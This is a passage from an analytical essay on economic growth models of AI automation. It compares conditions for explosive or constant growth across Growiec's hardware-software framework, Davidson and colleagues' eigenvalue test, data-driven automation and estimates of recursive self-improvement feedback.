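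If φ is positive, however, technology follows dA/dt ∝ A^(1+φ), as in the economy that automates only production, and becomes infinite at a finite date. A singularity in this model therefore doesn't require full automation. Automating production doesn't bring the date forward when φ is below κ and technology starts at the same growth rate, because human researchers determine how fast technology grows in both economies. With φ = 0.1 and initial technology growth of 2 per cent a year, the singularity is 500 years away in both economies.

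Without hardware progress, a positive φ is not enough to produce a singularity. Technology would grow faster than the stock of machines used in research, and growth would settle at the rate at which people can accumulate machines. Better hardware removes this limit. If φ is larger than κ, hardware is still scarce in both sectors, and technology follows dA/dt ∝ A^(1+κ). In that case, the same equation holds for every kind of automation with research capital, provided φ is below one.

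Who receives the income depends on what is scarce. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) shows that when people must perform one essential step of a task, automating more of the other steps pushes labour's share of output towards one. He contrasts Kodak with Instagram. Kodak automated parts of its business and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram was founded by fifteen people and supplied a comparable service without human input. In the partially automated economy with φ between zero and κ, human thought remains scarce until the singularity, so people who do cognitive work, rather than the owners of hardware, would receive nearly all of the exploding output.

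*Industry 4.0?* casts doubt on how the model includes a positive φ. A spillover in front of the research function multiplies the contribution of laboratory hardware as well as software. If technology grows without limit, a positive φ therefore makes each laboratory machine more effective without limit, which Growiec believes violates the laws of thermodynamics. In his own version, the spillover applies only to research software and hardware does not improve, so partial automation gives constant growth at best. Anyone who rejects unlimited hardware progress in production has the same reason to reject a positive φ of this kind in research.

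The evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find is also disputed. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated how research labour and research capital produced patent applications in the United States between 1968 and 2019. They found that the productivity of research labour rose by roughly 1 per cent a year, and concluded that research capital, not ideas, had become scarce. This weakens the case for a negative φ but does not establish a positive one. Patent applications are also an uncertain measure of new ideas, since a minor improvement and a major discovery may each count as one application.

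### Laboratories without machines

The remaining cases leave machines out of the physical side of research. People carry out the experiments by hand, although programs may tell them what to do. Because physical labour is fixed, research hardware improves only with A^κ, and it is scarcer than research software whether people or machines supply the instructions. For every kind of automation,

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ+κ)

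A singularity occurs if φ + κ exceeds one. If the sum is exactly one, technology grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on the number of workers and the physical work each can do. If it is below one, technology grows only as a power of time. Growiec gives this threshold for partial automation. It also applies to full automation, because workers can still carry out only a limited number of experiments, however many a program designs.

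The effect of slow technological progress on output depends on whether machines do all the production. Suppose φ = 0, κ = 0.5 and technology initially grows at 2 per cent a year. If machines do all the production, the gross growth rate of capital is proportional to A^0.5 and rises linearly. It doubles after 100 years and again after another 200, and it keeps rising forever, though each doubling takes longer than the last.

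If production still needs human thought, output can grow only as fast as technology in the long run, even if AI does all the thinking in research. Growth falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent after a century. This result conflicts with Growiec's table, which lists full automation of research as explosive without making an exception for economies that lack research capital. The two can be reconciled by assuming that fully automated research also uses machines for the physical work in the laboratory, since the economy then has research capital and does reach a singularity.

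Real laboratories also use machines, and Growiec and colleagues find that research capital is essential, with an elasticity of substitution between it and research labour of 0.7 to 0.8. Research limited only by a shortage of people to do the physical work is therefore an extreme case. But slow or expensive experiments could have a similar effect for a time if AI that designs them improves much faster than the equipment that carries them out.

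### The scenarios compared

The next table shows the growth rate of capital in each economy over time, as a multiple of the initial rate, with φ = 0, κ = 0.5 and no depreciation. Technology initially grows by 2 per cent a year, and each economy starts on its long-run path.

| Fully automated | Research capital | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 150 | Year 190 | Year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and research | With | 2 | infinite | no value | no value | no value |
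| Research only | With | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 20 | no value |
| Production only | With | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Neither | With | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Production, with or without research | Without | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Research only, or neither | Without | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

For about 160 years, growth accelerates more in the economy that automates only production than in the one that automates only research. The economy that automates only research then overtakes the other and reaches a singularity in year 200.

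The last table compares these paths with the conditions for a singularity, for any κ between zero and one and any φ below one. Its last column gives Growiec's published classification for φ of zero or more.

| Fully automated | Research capital | Scarce in research if φ = 0 | Growth if φ = 0 | Singularity if | Growiec's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and research | With | Hardware | Singularity | any φ | Explosive |
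| Research only | With | Hardware | Singularity | φ > −κ | Explosive |
| Production only | With | Human cognitive work | Rate rises exponentially | φ > 0 | Explosive |
| Neither | With | Human cognitive work | Constant rate | φ > 0 | Constant if φ = 0, explosive above |
| Production, with or without research | Without | Human physical labour | Rate rises as a power of time | φ > 1 − κ | Explosive |
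| Research only | Without | Human physical labour | Rate falls towards zero | φ > 1 − κ | Explosive |
| Neither | Without | Human physical labour | Rate falls towards zero | φ > 1 − κ | Stagnation below φ = 1 − κ, constant at it, explosive above |

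## The case for taking explosive growth seriously

Some economists use standard growth theory to argue that automation normally leads to accelerating growth. They reason that an economy that doubles all its inputs while also improving its ideas more than doubles its output. If output can pay for more of every input, growth accelerates. They think modern growth has been so steady because investment can produce more machines but not more workers.

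### Labour as the missing input

The current form of the argument comes largely from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Davidson started from two facts that seem to conflict. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, yet gross world product has grown faster and faster over the past 10,000 years.

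Davidson explained both the long acceleration of growth and the steady growth that followed by a change in how labour responded to output. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. Labour, capital and technology all grew with the economy and together had increasing returns, so growth accelerated. In the late nineteenth century, the demographic transition broke the link from output to labour, as higher incomes no longer led families to have more children. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth settled at a rate that balanced the rising number of researchers against the rising difficulty of research.

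Machines that can do people's work would restore the broken link, because output can pay for more of them. Davidson concluded that explosive growth could occur by 2100, and Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion in a review two years later. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, summarised that review in *Explosive Growth from AI*. The summary describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy, and puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. Epoch AI thinks higher confidence is unwarranted because several counterarguments are plausible and no model of economic growth is watertight.

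### The eigenvalue test

Davidson later worked with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek to turn this argument into a mathematical test. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, introduce it with an economy in which only technology and capital can grow:

dA/dt ∝ A^φ · K^λ

dK/dt ∝ A · K^β

Here λ is the exponent on capital in research and β its exponent in production. (They write the first exponent as 1 + φ, so their φ is lower by one than the φ used here.) The four exponents form a matrix:

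| | Exponent on A | Exponent on K |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas per year | φ | λ |
| New capital per year | 1 | β |

The economy reaches a singularity if this matrix has an eigenvalue above one. If technology grows at the rate g_A and capital at the rate g_K, the number of new ideas per year grows at the rate φ·g_A + λ·g_K, and new capital per year grows at g_A + β·g_K. When new ideas per year grow faster than the stock of ideas, the growth rate of technology rises, and the same holds for capital. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix multiplies some pair of growth rates without changing their ratio. If the largest eigenvalue is above one, both annual flows outgrow their stocks at some pair of growth rates. Both growth rates then rise, which makes the flows grow even faster.

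For today's economy, Davidson and colleagues set φ to −2.4 in the notation used here, based on Bloom and colleagues' work on how hard ideas are to find. They give capital an exponent of 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research. The next table starts from these figures and lets machines replace labour, which has an exponent of 0.6 in production and 0.9 in research. The eigenvalues and dates are new calculations. The date calculations exclude depreciation and assume that capital initially grows by 3 per cent a year on the long-run path.

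| Machines replace labour in | Largest eigenvalue | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | never |
| Research only | 0.72 | never |
| Production only | 1.03 | about 1,470 years |
| Both | 1.27 | about 147 years |

Ideas are equally hard to find in all four rows. Growth slows in the first row unless the population grows, and accelerates in the last because capital can replace both workers and researchers. The second row is consistent with the revised survey by Trammell and Korinek, who find that automated research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it on its own. The third row shows that an eigenvalue slightly above one may mean little in practice.

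### The test applied to hardware and software

In the hardware-software model with full automation and gross complements, hardware is scarce in both production and research. New capital is proportional to A^κ·K and new ideas to A^(φ+κ)·K, which gives this matrix:

| | Exponent on A | Exponent on K |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas per year | φ + κ | 1 |
| New capital per year | κ | 1 |

When φ is zero, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + κ. For example, if κ is 0.5 and technology and capital both grow by 2 per cent a year, both annual flows grow 1.5 times as fast, at 3 per cent. When progress augments only software, κ is zero and the eigenvalues are 1 and φ. For any φ below 1, the larger eigenvalue is 1, so growth is constant.

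For other values of φ, the eigenvalues are the two solutions of

x² − (1 + φ + κ)x + φ = 0

The larger solution is above one for every positive κ. With κ = 0.5, it is 1.28 when φ is −1 and 1.71 when φ is 0.5. The test therefore confirms the earlier result that a fully automated economy with hardware progress reaches a singularity even if ideas get much harder to find. The same holds for Cobb-Douglas technology, with 1 − θ in place of κ.

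When machines do all the production, and human labor limits research, and φ is zero, both eigenvalues equal exactly one. The test correctly rules out a singularity in this case, but not explosive growth in the wider sense. The growth rate of capital still rises forever because technology speeds up capital growth, even though capital does not speed up technology in return.

### Separate technologies for software, chips and everything else

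Computer chips have improved by many orders of magnitude while most of the economy has improved slowly, and a model with a single stock of ideas can't represent that difference. Davidson and colleagues therefore give software quality, hardware quality and general productivity each its own research sector. By hardware they mean only computers, so "chip quality" is a clearer name here for hardware quality, which is the number of calculations one chip can do.

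Software quality, chip quality and the number of chips determine how much work AI can do:

AI labour = software quality × chip quality × number of chips

AI labour does a share f of the tasks in each sector and people do the rest. The two combine in Cobb-Douglas form:

Effective labour = (human labour)^(1−f) · (AI labour)^f

Increasing AI labour tenfold raises effective labour by 12 per cent when f is 0.05, and tenfold when f is 1. Output funds both ordinary capital and chips, so more effective labour in production leads to more AI labour later.

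Each research sector also has its own degree of diminishing returns, d, which is the percentage by which research input must rise in the long run to improve the technology by one per cent. In the notation of the earlier sections, d is (1 − φ)/λ, where λ is now the exponent on research labour. Davidson and colleagues use the reciprocal of d, the percentage improvement from one per cent more research. Their figures correspond to a d of 3.1 for general productivity, 0.2 for chips and about 1 for software. One per cent more research therefore improves general productivity by about a third of a per cent and chip quality by 5 per cent. The figure for chips reflects Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

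Growth explodes only if these feedback loops together turn a one per cent rise in AI labour into a further rise of more than one per cent. Suppose that AI labour grows by one per cent while the human workforce stays constant. Research input in a sector then rises by f per cent, and the sector's technology eventually improves by f/d per cent. Better software and chips increase AI labour directly. Higher general productivity increases it indirectly, by raising output, which pays for more chips. Higher output also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output again. If capital's share of output is 0.4, this accumulation multiplies the first gain in output by 1/0.6. AI labour used in production also raises output. The first gain is 0.6·f per cent, because labour's share is 0.6, and capital accumulation multiplies it by 1/0.6, so output rises by f per cent in total.

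Adding the four effects gives the condition for explosive growth:

f_software/d_software + f_chips/d_chips + f_general/(0.6·d_general) + f_production > 1

Davidson and colleagues derive this condition from the eigenvalue test, assuming for simplicity that capital wears out completely each period. If the sum is above one, a one per cent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than one per cent.

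### How much automation is enough

With their estimates of diminishing returns, the condition becomes

f_software + 5·f_chips + 0.53·f_general + f_production > 1

| Sector | Contribution if AI does every task | Share AI must do if people do all the work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% (borderline) |
| Production | 1 | 100% (borderline) |
| General research | 0.53 | no share is enough |

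If AI does the same share of tasks in all four sectors, 13 per cent is enough for explosive growth. This threshold is much lower than in Growiec's model, where, with φ at zero, growth stays constant as long as production and research each have even one essential task that needs a person. The difference comes from how tasks combine: with Cobb-Douglas technology, adding ever more AI labour to 13 per cent of the tasks raises total output without limit, however slowly people do the other 87 per cent. Davidson and colleagues also study an economy with bottlenecks, where growth is explosive only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

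The threshold is also only the point where growth starts to accelerate. If the sum barely exceeds one, the acceleration could take centuries to become noticeable.

Two-thirds of the combined effect comes from chip research. If chip quality stopped improving, the threshold for all the remaining sectors would rise from 13 to about 40 per cent. The 13 per cent figure therefore depends on the decades-long trend of Moore's law continuing to hold for future research.

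Software research on its own is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that automating AI research would be enough to start intense feedback loops, and that the automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems of automation. Davidson and colleagues cite two estimates for software. The first, for the chess program Stockfish, implies a d of about 1.2, so even full automation of software research would not be enough. The second, for several kinds of software, implies a d of about 0.77, so AI would need to do about 77 per cent of the research. Present estimates therefore leave open whether Aschenbrenner's claim holds without help from other sectors.

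These estimates come from comparing the growth in the quality of algorithms with the growth in the inputs to research on them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the usual reasoning that if quality has grown faster, the returns to research are strong enough to outweigh its rising difficulty, so d in the condition above is below one.

The comparison can indicate whether an explosion would happen, but not how soon. Suppose AI takes over all software research when software quality is tripling every year, and d is 0.77. If twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, software quality becomes infinite after about 4 years. If researchers get in one another's way, so twice as many make only 1.4 times as much progress, it takes about 8 years. The value of d is the same in both cases, since data on past growth cannot be used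 to separate the gain from extra researchers from the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The six-year simulation

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that produces a singularity within six years, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere. In the simplified condition, software research contributes 1, chip research 0.25, production 0.05 and general research 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Software research alone would only bring the total to the threshold of 1, so most of the margin above it comes from automating 5 per cent of the tasks in chip research.

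The next table shows how the total changes with the two most doubtful assumptions.

| | Chips keep improving | Chip quality fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Software, d = 1 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Software, d = 1.2 (Stockfish) | 1.15 | 0.90 |

Only the last combination prevents an explosion, but among the others, a lower total delays it. The assumptions therefore affect the six-year timing more than they affect whether an explosion happens.

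The six-year figure reflects the very fast growth in software and computing power at the start of the simulation. Without depreciation, halving all the initial growth rates would double the time the same equations take to reach a singularity. The simulation also starts with AI already doing all software research, so it doesn't forecast when that will happen. The date of a singularity would depend both on when AI takes over that research and on how long growth takes to reach the singularity afterward.

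### Data as the source of growth

Research is only one way for output to improve machines. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which the improvement comes from data that people and machines generate as they work. For example, developers can use a call centre's transcripts or a law firm's case files to train AI for similar work.

In the model, the economy consists of many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. More data on a task makes machines more productive at it, which affects growth in two ways: machines already in use produce more, and firms switch further tasks from people to machines once machines become cheaper. Data also lasts indefinitely and can help with related tasks.

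If the capital stock is fixed, the second effect is slow in the long run, with the share of tasks that people do falling only as a power of time. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people still do them more cheaply. Automation may also be uneven. A core of industries with abundant data can automate rapidly and produce data mostly useful to itself, while automation in the rest of the economy is delayed until that data spreads.

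Once people can invest in more capital, however, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Farboodi and colleagues obtain this result even when tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly.

A simplified version of the fully automated limit shows why. Let D be the stock of data and let capital's productivity be proportional to D^η. Output is then proportional to D^η·K, and both new data and investment are proportional to output:

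dD/dt ∝ D^η · K

dK/dt ∝ D^η · K

These equations are the same as those of the automated economy with Cobb-Douglas technology, with data in place of technology and η in place of 1 − θ. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + η, so any positive η produces a singularity. This holds even when η is 0.1 and each doubling of the stock of data raises the productivity of capital by only 7 per cent, because the stock keeps doubling.

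Workers would share little of this growth. Farboodi and colleagues describe labour as training its own replacement. Wages rise at first as machines make the economy more productive, then stagnate as people do a shrinking share of the tasks.

The tasks in this model can be strong complements, but hardware and software are not separate inputs. Data makes all capital more productive, so a robot with better training data does more physical work as well as following better instructions. In Growiec's model, training data would instead improve AI skill, which affects only software, so growth would settle at a constant rate if hardware and software were gross complements. *Data-Driven Automation* therefore removes the need for research, but not for progress that keeps making capital more productive.

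### The strength of feedback today

The conditions above describe economies much more automated than today's. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham, Halperin and seven other economists conclude that AI probably doesn't yet improve AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more human labour or computing power, but that this feedback is getting stronger.

The economists measure AI capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general ability. Judging by past models, one more point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. More efficient algorithms need less computing power for the same result. The economists also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so one per cent more effort has come with about one per cent more efficiency. Another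 point therefore takes about 15 per cent more research effort. For the process to sustain itself, each extra point has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The economists use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use. Each round of improvement therefore supplies about 60 per cent of the research effort needed for the next one of the same size. The economists acknowledge that engineers' estimates of their own productivity are hard to interpret, but the estimates have clearly risen.

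The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of past progress. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite Ho's estimate of a tenfold annual gain across all stages of development. With that figure and no other change, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, which is below the present 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort had been quadrupling each year instead of tripling, the threshold would be about 19 per cent.

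In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists wrote that the calibration was very loose and meant as a first draft. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration in capabilities.

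This calibration leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing power and data. The economists expect that loop to be slower, but it could still make up the shortfall. If the 60 per cent is taken as the software term in Davidson and colleagues' condition, AI would have to do about 6 per cent of the tasks in chip research, general research and production to bring the total to one. Most of that contribution would again come from chips.

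AI research might also accelerate without much effect on most of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Computers already outperform people on many well-defined optimisation problems, where it is easy to check whether a change is an improvement. AI could become much better at such problems without a similar gain in work that requires scarce data or has no clear measure of success, in which case the efficiency of algorithms would accelerate but output would not.

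So far the link to output appears weak. The economists cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

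## The case for a constant, higher growth rate

The economies in the last section reach infinite output because ideas or data keep making capital more productive. Growiec thinks ideas cannot do this forever because they improve only software. He expects software eventually to become abundant and hardware scarce, after which the economy can grow no faster than its stock of hardware. Full automation would raise the growth rate a great deal, but the rate would stay constant afterward. The numerical examples below are new calculations, except those credited to Growiec or his co-authors.

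### Ideas as instructions

Growiec and colleagues describe technology as a "repository of codes", a library of instructions for getting more output from a given amount of hardware. It includes scientific theories, catalogues of facts and blueprints. This view of ideas comes from the economist Paul Romer's 1990 work, and Growiec and colleagues add that machines can follow the instructions too.

An airline that finds shorter routes can carry more passengers with the same aircraft. The route is an instruction, but it affects output as extra aircraft would. To conclude that ideas improve only software, Growiec and colleagues therefore need the further premise that physical work can vary only in quantity, not in quality. They treat a more precise tool as better software, because it directs the same physical action more accurately, and a more powerful machine as more hardware. They also hold that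 the laws of thermodynamics rule out endless gains in energy efficiency.

Their model allows gains like the airline's, but only up to a limit. Even with perfect routes, a given fleet can carry only so many passengers. This limit is the ceiling *a* introduced earlier, the output that one unit of hardware produces when it has all the instructions it can use.

### Signs that hardware is becoming scarce

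For the United States between 1968 and 2019, Growiec and colleagues estimate that software grew by 3.5 per cent a year and hardware by 1.8 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the assumed technological progress of 1.5 per cent a year, which they count entirely as software. Excluding it, software grew by about 2 per cent a year, only slightly faster than hardware.

Another version of the estimates, which lets the mix of physical and mental tasks within each occupation change over time, gives stronger support. In this version, software grows by 3.9 per cent a year and hardware by 0.7 per cent, though technology accounts for only 0.7 percentage points of the 3.2-point difference. But it applies West German data on job tasks to American workers and extends the trends beyond the years the data cover.

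Prices also suggest that hardware is getting scarcer. Growiec and colleagues find that the price of hardware rose rapidly over the period while the price of software hardly changed. The classification affects this result too. They count buildings entirely as hardware and assume that people in mental occupations use equipment that is mostly software. That probably puts most computers in the software category, and computer prices fell faster than those of any other equipment.

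Income shares may offer a clearer test, since the scarcer of two complements earns a growing share. Growiec expects income to flow first to the owners of digital software, while software replaces human thought, and later to the owners of compute and robots. He places today's economy in the first phase. A sustained shift in income from software to compute would be good evidence that hardware had become the bottleneck.

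### The limiting growth rate

Under full automation, output per unit of capital is F(1, Aψ̄χ̄). As technology improves, this approaches *a*. The economy then follows the AK model with *a* in place of B, so capital and output both grow at the rate

g = s·a − δ

Technology does not appear in this formula. The next table shows how it drops out, using σ = 0.5, equal weights, a saving rate of 20 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent.

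| Software per unit of hardware | Y/K | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 31.4% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 34.96% |

The first tenfold increase in software adds 16 percentage points to growth, the second adds 3, and the third adds less than half a point.

Faster research gets the economy to the limiting rate sooner. Suppose two economies start in the first row of the table, with technology growing by 2 per cent a year in one and 20 per cent in the other. The first takes 97 years to reach 30 per cent growth, and the second takes less than 10. Both end up growing by 35 per cent a year, but the first stays about 36 years behind, which makes the second about 260,000 times larger. Research can therefore greatly affect how rich people become, even though it doesn't affect the long-run growth rate.

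Long-run growth depends on saving, as it depended on research in the industrial economy. Raising the saving rate from 20 to 40 per cent increases growth from 35 to 75 per cent a year.

Partial automation can also lead to constant growth driven by capital, provided laboratories use machines and φ is positive. Growiec gives a growth rate of the same form for that case.

The formula leaves open how high the constant rate is. That depends on *a*, which is very sensitive to σ. If w is the weight on hardware in the production function, Y/K can rise to

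w^(−σ/(1−σ))

times its starting value. Growiec and colleagues set w at 0.44 and σ at 0.83 to match American data. The table keeps their weight and varies σ, for an economy that starts with Y/K at 0.35 and growth of 2 per cent a year.

| σ | Highest Y/K, as a multiple of its starting value | Limiting growth rate | Increase in software per unit of hardware needed to reach half the highest Y/K |
|---|---|---|---|
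| 0.5 | 2.3 | 11% | 1.3-fold |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 19% | 3.2-fold |
| 0.83 | 61 | about 420% | 46,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 1,600 | over 11,000% | 65 billion-fold |

At the value of σ that Growiec and colleagues use, the economy's growth rate keeps rising while software per unit of hardware grows many thousandfold. Output never becomes infinite, but for a long time its growth could look much like that of an economy where it does. The 420 per cent figure shows that gross complementarity alone does not keep growth moderate. It is not a forecast, because the calibration rests on five decades in which software per unit of hardware only a little more than doubled.

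### An acceleration to 20 or 30 per cent a year

Growiec and colleagues forecast slower growth, on different grounds. They argue that output will eventually grow as fast as compute. If compute keeps pace with Moore's law, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year, world output will grow at that rate too, instead of the present 2 to 3 per cent. At the top of that range, growth would reach the threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu use for "explosive growth", but it would not accelerate further.

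The past growth of compute is probably not a good guide here. Compute has been able to outgrow the rest of the economy because it started as a small part of the capital stock. If it makes up 5 per cent of capital and grows by 25 per cent a year while total capital grows by 3 per cent, it would become the entire capital stock in less than 16 years. From then on it could grow only as fast as total capital, at the rate *s·a − δ*.

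For that rate to be between 20 and 30 per cent, with the same saving and depreciation as before, Y/K would have to settle between 1.25 and 1.75, about four to five times the 0.35 of the example economy. If capital consisted mostly of computers, Y/K would have to be higher still, because computers wear out or become obsolete quickly. Growiec and colleagues use a depreciation rate of 31.5 per cent a year for computers, compared with 2.6 per cent for buildings. At the computer rate, Y/K would have to be between 2.6 and 3.1.

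The past growth rate of compute is also uncertain. Growiec and colleagues quote an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity has grown by 58 per cent a year since the 1980s, about twice the rate in their forecast. Part of any such growth comes from better chips, which they count as additional capital. If chips stopped improving, the only way to increase compute would be to make more of them. The forecast is best read as a rough order of magnitude, which is how Growiec and colleagues describe it too.

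The case for a constant, higher growth rate also depends on full automation. Growiec and colleagues consider this "quite likely", citing philosophical and economic arguments and a survey of AI experts. Their growth model assumes full automation, so it cannot show that this will happen. If some essential production task always needs a person, they expect growth to stay near its present rate or rise slightly, or to slow if research gets harder.

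Workers may gain little from the acceleration. When AI can replace human thought perfectly and markets are competitive, wages stay constant however fast output grows. When AI is an imperfect substitute, wages can rise, but more slowly than output. In both cases labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growiec and colleagues suggest that governments could redistribute the returns to compute or that ownership of compute could be spread widely.

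Even constant growth could not continue indefinitely. At 25 per cent a year, output would become almost five billion times larger in a century. The model allows this because it assumes that energy and raw materials never run short. Over such long periods, a constant growth rate is as much an idealisation as infinite output.

Scarcity could also end the constant rate by speeding growth up. When hardware earns nearly all income, an idea that gets more work out of hardware becomes far more valuable than another improvement in software. Growiec and colleagues expect this to draw research towards the "post-digital" breakthroughs described earlier. One breakthrough would only raise growth to a higher constant rate, but a regular series of them would amount to unlimited hardware progress, and growth would keep accelerating.

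### Knowledge spillovers inside software

If ideas improve software only, the same should be true in laboratories. But as noted earlier, a positive knowledge spillover in front of the research function improves laboratory hardware too. This follows from constant returns to scale:

A^φ · Φ(X, S) = Φ(A^φ·X, A^φ·S)

In their 2024 paper, Growiec and colleagues place the spillover inside software instead:

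dA/dt = Φ(ζN + K, A^φ·(hN + ψχK))

The exponent φ has a different meaning in this version. At φ = 1, technology has the same effect on software in research as in production, and the paper calls this no spillover. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is above one and harder if it is below one. If φ is below zero, research output falls as technology accumulates, with all other inputs held constant.

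However large φ is, each laboratory machine can now contribute at most b ideas a year, so if machines do the physical work, dA/dt can never exceed b·K. The other version has no such limit. With the φ term in front of the function and φ = 1, if capital grew by 30 per cent a year, the growth rate of technology would itself eventually rise by 30 per cent a year.

Moving the spillover inside software removes one way to reach a singularity. Suppose that production and research both still need human thought, and that ideas improve hardware in factories but not in laboratories. Any positive φ then leads to a singularity if the spillover is in front. If it is inside software, new ideas per year are at most proportional to capital. Investment is at most proportional to technology, because a fixed number of people can supply only so many instructions with each set of ideas. Since capital and technology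 limit each other's growth in this way, they can grow at most exponentially.

The protection is incomplete, because the economy still reaches a singularity if machines do all the production and ideas improve factory hardware without limit, even though each laboratory machine contributes a fixed number of ideas. The position of the spillover also makes no difference with a Cobb-Douglas research function, because any power of A can be moved from inside software to the front. In his slides of May 2025, Growiec puts the spillover back in front of the function and lets φ range from zero to one.

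With full automation and only software progress, neither version changes the limiting growth rate of output. If φ is negative in the 2024 version, technology grows more slowly than capital but without limit, so Y/K still approaches *a*.

### Bounded AI skill

The ceiling on AI skill may not prevent an explosion. Growiec and colleagues think the practical ceiling may be much lower than the best possible code would allow. They assume that human skill has a limit too, because people cannot rewire their brains, do not live long enough to learn indefinitely, and gain less from each extra year of education.

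Whether the limit on AI skill stops the growth rate from rising depends on whether technology is fixed. In a fully automated Cobb-Douglas economy with fixed technology, the growth rate stops rising when skill reaches its limit. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, is proportional to ψ^(1−θ) in this economy, where ψ is AI skill. In an example with θ equal to one half, Y/K starts at 0.35 and the economy grows at 2 per cent a year. If skill rises from a quarter of its maximum to the maximum, Y/K doubles and growth rises to 9 per cent. If skill starts at 1 per cent of its maximum, Y/K eventually rises tenfold and growth reaches 65 per cent.

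A limit on AI skill does not keep growth constant if technology keeps improving. Suppose AI skill has reached its maximum, growth stands at 9 per cent, and human researchers improve technology by 2 per cent a year. Growth then keeps accelerating, as in the earlier economy that automates only production, and reaches 23 per cent after 69 years. If machines also do the research, there is a singularity. A higher limit on skill brings the singularity closer. Without depreciation, code that is four times as good halves the time remaining.

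With gross complements, the limit is unnecessary. When σ is 0.5 and there are 100 units of software per unit of hardware, a fourfold increase in AI skill raises growth from 34.6 to 34.9 per cent. In the long run, skill has no effect on growth, because better technology makes software abundant at any skill level. Skill matters more during the transition. With one unit of software per unit of hardware, the same increase raises growth from 15 to 27 per cent.

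Bounded skill therefore prevents acceleration only if technology also stops improving, or if hardware is already the bottleneck. In practice, gains in skill are hard to tell apart from gains in technology. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models need for the same result has halved about every eight months. If programs are getting closer to the best way of doing a known task, this is a gain in skill and has to end. At that pace, a program with 1 per cent of the best possible efficiency would reach the limit in less than four and a half years. If the gains instead come from discovering new methods that are useful for many tasks, they belong to technology, for which Growiec and colleagues see no limit.

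### Machines that cannot run software

Most capital, such as buildings, roads, pipes and furnaces, cannot run programs. In Growiec's framework, this does not prevent explosive growth as computers improve. His 2019 model divides hardware into physical labour, traditional capital and programmable hardware, and treats the three as substitutes. The 2024 version adds ordinary machines and compute together.

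If ordinary machines and compute are substitutes, the share of compute in capital affects only the speed of growth. In the Cobb-Douglas economy with θ at one half, reducing the long-run share of compute from 100 to 10 per cent divides Y/K by about 3.2. Without depreciation, the singularity still occurs but takes about 3.2 times as long to arrive.

The outcome is different if compute and ordinary machines are complements. Divide capital into ordinary machines, M, and compute, C, and let q be the quality of compute, the amount of useful work that each unit does. Better chips and better programs both raise q. With σ = 0.5 between the two kinds of capital and equal weights, output is

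Y = 2·M·qC/(M + qC)

Investors get the most output from a given capital stock when the last unit spent on each kind of capital adds the same amount. Setting the two gains equal gives M = √q·C, so compute makes up 1/(1 + √q) of the capital stock. Output is then

Y = 2qK/(1 + √q)²

This output rises from 0.5K when q is 1 towards 2K as q goes to infinity. With Cobb-Douglas technology and equal weights, the best division is always half and half, and output is √q·K/2, which grows without limit as q rises. If the two kinds of capital are perfect substitutes, investors put everything into compute as soon as q exceeds one, and output is q·K/2.

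The table compares the three cases. The growth rates are for σ = 0.5, with 20 per cent saving and 5 per cent depreciation.

| Quality of compute (q) | Compute's share of capital, σ = 0.5 | Y/K, σ = 0.5 | Growth, σ = 0.5 | Y/K, Cobb-Douglas | Y/K, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.89 | 12.8% | 1 | 2 |
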